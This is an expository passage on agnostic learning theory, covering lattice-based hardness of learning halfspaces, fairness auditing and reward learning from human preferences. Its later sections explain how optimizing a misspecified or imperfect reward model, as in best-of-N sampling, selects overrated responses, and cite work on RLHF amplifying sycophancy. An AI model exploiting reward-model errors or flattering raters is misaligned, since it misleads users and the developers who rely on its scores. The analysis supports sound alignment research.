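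Oded Regev introduced Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations. The secret is a vector s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a random vector x and a number y. The task is to tell whether every y is the inner product of s and x plus a small random error, reduced modulo q, or every y is random and unrelated to x. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would recover s from little more than n equations, but elimination combines equations, and the errors accumulate. Huang and Juba assume that LWE takes nearly exponential time, meaning that no algorithm solves it in time 2^(n^(1−a)) for any fixed a above 0.

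The reduction starts from a version of LWE with Gaussian x and a smaller modulus T. It replaces y with a positive label if y lies in the lower half of its range and a negative label otherwise. If y was random, the labels are coin tosses and every halfspace has a risk of one half. If there is a secret s, the labels alternate in bands of width T/2 perpendicular to s, and the first band on one side of the origin is positive. Gaussian data thin out with distance from the centre, so each positive band on that side contains slightly more data than the negative band just beyond it. On the other side, the labels are reversed. A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin perpendicular to s therefore does slightly better than guessing. With bands 0.1 wide and negligible noise, it is right about 52 percent of the time. A learner with ε smaller than this advantage would find a rule that beats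 guessing, which would reveal that a secret exists.

All these lattice-based theorems depend on assumptions that somebody might refute. In November 2026, Anthropic published a collection of new results on lattice cryptography. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that structured lattices have algebraic properties that make cryptographic systems more efficient, and the attack exploits that structure.

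Plain LWE has no such structure, because its vectors x are random. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the systems are secure.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned the time needed to solve satisfiability problems. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound conditioned on the hypothesis now has a false premise, but the halfspace theorems above rest on other assumptions. CIRG mentions slightly sub-exponential classical attacks that use the refutation, but these too are on structured lattices.

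### Auditing a rule for unfair treatment

Huang and Juba applied their construction to a question about fairness. Suppose that an auditor has people's characteristics x and the yes-or-no decisions y that some rule made about them, and wants to know whether the rule treats any subgroup differently from the population as a whole. The unfairness towards a subgroup S is

|P(x in S)·P(y = yes) − P(x in S and y = yes)|.

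If half the population belongs to S, and the rule approves 40 percent of people overall but 30 percent of those in S, the unfairness is |0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3| = 0.05.

When the possible subgroups are all the halfspaces through the origin and x is Gaussian, the same LWE assumption implies that no polynomial-time auditor can always find a subgroup whose unfairness is within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the largest. Nor can it always find one with at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the largest unfairness, for any polynomial p. With coin-toss labels every subgroup has zero unfairness, while with banded labels the subgroup defined by the secret direction has positive unfairness. An auditor that reliably found a subgroup with that fraction of the largest unfairness could tell the two kinds of labels apart, and so solve LWE.

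An auditor can still check a short list of subgroups one by one. The theorem applies when the subgroups are defined by combinations of many characteristics and there are too many to list. In that case, an efficient audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the rule is fair.

### What a computer can do

Efficient agnostic learning is possible whenever a program can carry out ERM efficiently and the sample is large enough for uniform convergence. For example, if H consists of all linear combinations of some fixed functions, such as 1, x and x², least-squares regression efficiently finds the combination with the lowest squared loss on the sample. The choice of loss matters, because thresholding this combination to get yes-or-no answers does not generally give the halfspace with the fewest mistakes.

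Kearns and colleagues gave an efficient method for step functions on a line. With 1,000 examples and 10 steps, there are about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to place the breaks, but dynamic programming avoids trying them all. The program sorts the examples and computes, for each i and j, the best function with j steps on the first i examples. To find this function, it tries every possible number k of examples in the last step. It sets the height of that step to the mean of the last k labels and looks up the best function with j − 1 steps for the other i − k examples in a table of earlier results. The table has 10,000 entries, and each requires about 1,000 comparisons at most. Fitting a polynomial to the last k examples, instead of taking the mean of their labels, extends the method to piecewise polynomials.

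For halfspaces, assumptions about the instances help, although Huang and Juba's theorem limits how much. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio fit a polynomial to the labels by minimising the absolute error, then turn its values into yes-or-no answers. This works when the inputs are Gaussian because a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² approximates any halfspace well on average. According to Tiegel, the method reaches opt + ε in time n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for any fixed ε. But the exponent is of order 100 at ε = 0.1, and Tiegel proved that no algorithm can do much better if the lattice assumption holds. Kalai and colleagues also have an algorithm for conjunctions that needs no assumption about the instances. It takes time roughly 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is far less than 3ⁿ but still not polynomial.

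Efficient algorithms can also achieve a risk of at most C·opt + ε for some constant C. Huang and Juba credit Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis with such an algorithm for halfspaces through the origin when the instances have a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. The same four researchers showed that minimizing a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes, as many practical methods do, cannot achieve this guarantee for any constant C, even on Gaussian data. The guarantee is compatible with the LWE theorem because the theorem's hard cases have opt just below one half, so a bound of twice opt is nearly 1 and therefore uninformative.

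A learner that relies on Gaussian data gives no guarantee when the data are not Gaussian, and its user may be unable to tell whether they are. Testable learning, a framework from 2023, adds a check. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines the requirement this way: the algorithm must either output a good hypothesis or report that the assumption about the instances failed, and it must not report failure when the assumption holds. The algorithm may accept data that violate the assumption if its hypothesis is still good. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) extends the check to assumptions about label noise. When the test accepts, the learner supplies a certificate that its error is near-optimal.

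Smoothed agnostic learning instead weakens the benchmark by comparing the learner with the best rule that still does well after slight random changes to the instances. A 2024 paper introduced the model for points in ordinary space and obtained efficient algorithms for a much broader range of distributions than before. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) extends it to instances made of yes-or-no variables, where a natural small change is to flip a few variables. If each variable has a 1 percent chance of flipping, an instance that satisfies a conjunction of 100 variables will still satisfy it only about 37 percent of the time. A learner judged against robust rules would not have to match such a fragile conjunction.

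## What does the guarantee promise when the thing being learned is what people value?

Developers often cannot write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, so they collect human judgements and fit a function to them. This function, called a reward model, scores the system's outputs, and further training pushes the system towards high scores. The agnostic framework suits this problem because nobody expects a family of neural networks to contain an exact description of what people value.

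### Reward learning as an agnostic problem

In the usual set-up, a person reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and picks the better response. An instance is the prompt with its two responses, A and B, and the label is the person's pick. H is a family of reward functions r, each of which gives every response a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns these numbers into a prediction:

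P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model assigned to the option the person picked. If r scores A two points above B, the predicted probability of picking A is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B.

Here the agnostic guarantee is that the learned function's expected log loss on new comparisons is probably close to the lowest in H, provided the comparisons have the same mix of prompts, responses and people as the training data. It covers only the prediction of choices, and even the best function in H may predict them badly. Because risk is an average, a function with low risk can still make large errors on a few people or cases. A system that optimizes the reward produces responses from a different distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. People also make mistakes,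 so a function can predict their choices well and still be wrong about what they value.

Some failures of realizability are harmless. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes no predicted choice. As Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, point out, it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged under a common training objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the language model's distribution over responses.)

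Suppose raters score the good response to an easy prompt 9 and the poor one 7, and score the good response to a hard prompt 5 and the poor one 3, while H contains only functions that ignore difficulty. The best fit to the ratings gives good responses 7 and poor ones 5, which misses each rating by 2 but exactly matches the difference between the two responses to each prompt. Lee and colleagues prove that, for finite classes, fitting differences removes the misspecification term from the error bound. For linear classes, differences can be noisier than ratings, so neither fitting differences nor fitting ratings is always better.

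### When the best reward function is a poor one

Suppose three people rank responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each person is consistent, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores matches all three majorities. If every person compares every pair equally often, the score-based predictor with the lowest log loss gives all three responses the same score. Its loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss, while a predictor that didn't rely on scores could reach 0.637, and more data cannot close that gap. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) lists this kind of disagreement among the sources of misspecification.

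The best-fitting scores can even reverse the direction of people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses and a similar cycle. Measured in log-odds, people's preferences favour one pair of responses over the other, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives the favoured pair the lower average score.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can happen without any cycle. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each setting of the model's parameters implies a reward for every response, equal to β·log(new probability / original probability), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. These reward functions form H. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts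 and responses, so H usually omits the true reward. With unlimited data, DPO picks the member of H that best predicts the comparisons, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears.

In their example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and people choose exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts. The model has one parameter and starts by giving each response a probability of 1/3. Up to a constant, H contains only the rewards (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the best fit is close to α = 1. This fit predicts those comparisons almost perfectly, but it ranks the first response above the second, even though the second has the higher true reward. With β = 10, optimizing the fitted reward lowers the model's average true reward from 2 to about 1.97. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit is about α = −0.43, which correctly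 ranks the second response highest. The learner's excess risk is zero in both cases.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the policy that best fits the preferences need not be the policy in the class that is closest to the right one, unless the loss rises in proportion to the distance from the right policy. Gopalan and colleagues instead enlarge H by adding auxiliary variables to DPO, and report better agreement with held-out human preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy under ideal conditions if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy.

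### What an average can hide

Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer short answers, 10 percent prefer long ones, and the data do not record who rated what. The best possible prediction gives the short answer a probability of 0.9. Its risk is about 0.33, but its average loss on the minority's choices is 2.30. A larger H would not help, because the instances don't contain the information needed to distinguish the raters. A system that maximises this reward will give everyone short answers, including the minority who prefer long ones.

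*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that a model can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. The auditing theorem above limits how well developers can search for such groups.

### What optimization does to small errors

Suppose a language model produces 1,000 responses to a prompt with equal probability. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these has a true value of 0.9. It gives the remaining response a score of 1, although its true value is 0. The mean squared error is only 0.001, but a system that always outputs the highest-scoring response will output the worthless one. Its regret, the true value lost compared with the best available response, is 0.9.

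Many systems use a milder kind of optimization called best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. In this example, the chance that the overrated response is among the N drawn is 1 percent when N = 10, 63 percent when N = 1,000 and more than 99 percent when N = 5,000.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the general case. Let E be the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's responses, and let the coverage coefficient C measure how far a target policy departs from the original model. If the target always gives one response that the original gives one time in 1,000, C is 1,000. The reward model's average error on the target's responses can be as large as √(C·E), which is 1 in the example above.

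They prove that, for any attainable C of at least 16, every method of selecting the response has a regret of at least ¼√(C·E) under some combination of true reward and reward model. With C = 10,000 and E = 0.0001, this lower bound is 0.25, although the typical error on the original responses is only 0.01.

For best-of-N, the upper bound on regret is of order C/N + √(N·E), ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards. With a larger N, the sample is more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain an overrated one. Even the best choice of N guarantees only regret of order E^(1/3), while other methods can achieve order √E.

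One such method, inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely a response can be than under the original model. Its regret is of order √(C·E), and drawing more responses does not weaken that bound. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell while the reward model's scores stayed high, but the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not fall.

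All of this can happen even if H contains the true reward, because a finite sample leaves some errors in the learned reward and optimization selects responses that benefit from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws the same distinction between fitting preference data well and using the fitted reward as a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a two-point example in which a reward looks predictive in training, but optimizing it lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs.

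A developer can partly correct for the shift by retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot supply information about responses missing from the original data.

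### From choices to values

The arguments so far assume that people's choices reflect what they value. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60 percent of the time, a perfect predictor of their choices will score the wrong answer higher. A learner needs a model of how people err to recover their values from such data.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the action's long-run value, and β now measures how reliably the person picks better actions. No model of how people choose is exactly right, so it matters how much the model's errors distort the inferred reward.

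Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and values high numbers if a parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The only observed pick is 1, so θ appears to be near 1 under the assumed model. In fact θ is near 0, but the person hugely overvalues a sliver of numbers around 1. The sliver is so narrow that the real and assumed probabilities barely differ overall, but this also makes the example unrealistic, since the person would almost never pick from it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their proof places the bias at exactly the actions in the data.

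They also prove a more encouraging result. If the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c, then the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

Their experiments were consistent with this. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the randomness of their moves or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the task was to infer the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also collected play from 10 people, trained a policy to imitate it, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, so the results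 provide little evidence about values with many dimensions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still favour very different behaviour. They add that data rarely identify a single reward function, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong concavity should hold.

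Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if it is wrong about nothing but the rationality parameter β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification.

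None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number γ by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward does not change the behaviour these models predict. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore cannot determine whether the reward includes such a term. If the true γ is 0.98, the term can change behaviour, because it is equivalent to a bonus of 0.01·Φ(next state). If Φ = 1,000 at one state, the bonus is 10 for every arrival there.

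Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the error in γ can be arbitrarily small. In the later work, Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can still be about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the worst case over all reward functions. A wrong discount factor does no harm if, for example, only one transition between states carries reward. Hong and colleagues show that the effect of a wrong discount factor grows at most linearly with the error, but only under their concavity assumption.

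Learning the model of human error from the same data does not solve the problem in general. Someone who always maximises a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always minimises −R, so even perfectly accurate predictions cannot show which explanation is right. Skalse and Abate credit Armstrong and Mindermann with proving that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such degenerate solutions.

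### Wrong rewards that choose well

A system can also choose well when its reward estimates are badly wrong. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, consider two actions with true rewards (20, 3) and a family that contains only rewards of the form (3θ, θ). Fitting the first action exactly requires θ ≈ 6.7, and fitting the second requires θ = 3. A least-squares fit always lands between these values, however often the learner tries each action. The estimates range from (9, 3) to (20, 6.7), so the better action always has the higher estimated reward.

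The same is true of rewards (20, 18). Even the closest member of the family is off by at least 8.5 on one of them, although the rewards differ by only 2. The family helps here because it ranks the first action higher whenever θ is positive. If the true rewards were (18, 20), the estimates would still rank the first action higher, and the learner would lose 2 on every choice.

Banerjee and Gopalan identify the sets of true rewards for which every weighting of the data leaves the best action ranked first. For these, the total regret of standard algorithms grows only as the square root of the number of choices made, whereas in the worst case under misspecification it grows in proportion to that number. Good decisions are therefore possible even when opt is high. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee's example shows that a bad decision is also possible when prediction is nearly perfect.

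### Competing with the best policy

Since prediction error is an unreliable guide to decisions, another approach is to apply the agnostic guarantee to the decisions themselves. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies a learner that must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best in a class Π. This avoids the mismatch between predicting and optimizing, but the learner has to observe the true rewards, which it can't do when the reward is what people value.

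Even with true rewards, the problem is much harder than classification. One labelled example tests every classifier at once, whereas running a policy reveals only the consequences of its own actions. With A actions and k steps, some classes require on the order of

min(A^k, |Π|, number of states × A)/ε²

samples, even if the learner can query a simulator at any state. For 2 actions and 30 steps, A^k is about a billion.

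Li shows that, with a simulator, the worst-case number of samples depends on the spanning capacity of the policy class Π, a measure of how widely its policies can spread through an environment. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee efficient learning unless the class also meets an extra condition.

Expert advice helps most when the expert's policy belongs to Π. In that case, a learner that can ask the expert for the long-run value of any action needs a number of samples polynomial in log|Π|, A and k. If the expert's policy lies outside Π, the number of samples needed can grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity.

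*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the learner's class contains the expert. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a guarantee for imitation that weakens gradually as this assumption fails. Its benchmark is the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in a run. This probability can be high even when the two nearly always agree. If they have an independent 1 percent chance of disagreeing at each step, it reaches 63 percent after 100 steps.

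### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

The hardness theorems for halfspaces rule out a general guarantee for fast training of reward models, but they don't imply that training will fail on a particular set of comparisons. Typical families of neural networks can express halfspaces, so a fast training method that came near the best network on every data source would contradict the assumptions behind those theorems. Using log loss does not avoid this, because a loss clearly below that of a coin toss would already separate structured labels from random ones. But the hard data sources are constructed to hide their structure, and none of these theorems shows that human preferences have such a form.

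Developers can measure a trained model's risk directly. With 10,000 held-out comparisons, the measured accuracy is within 1.6 percentage points of the true accuracy with probability at least 99 percent. But they cannot determine opt from this test. If a reward model predicts 75 percent of choices, its developer cannot tell how many of the errors come from random disagreement, from the limits of H, or from training that failed to find the best function in H.

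Faster algorithms would not close the four gaps. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee's example already assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum, and in best-of-N sampling more computation can make the outcome worse. To find out what optimization has done, developers need new human judgements of the optimized system's responses, because such responses may be rare or absent in the original comparisons.
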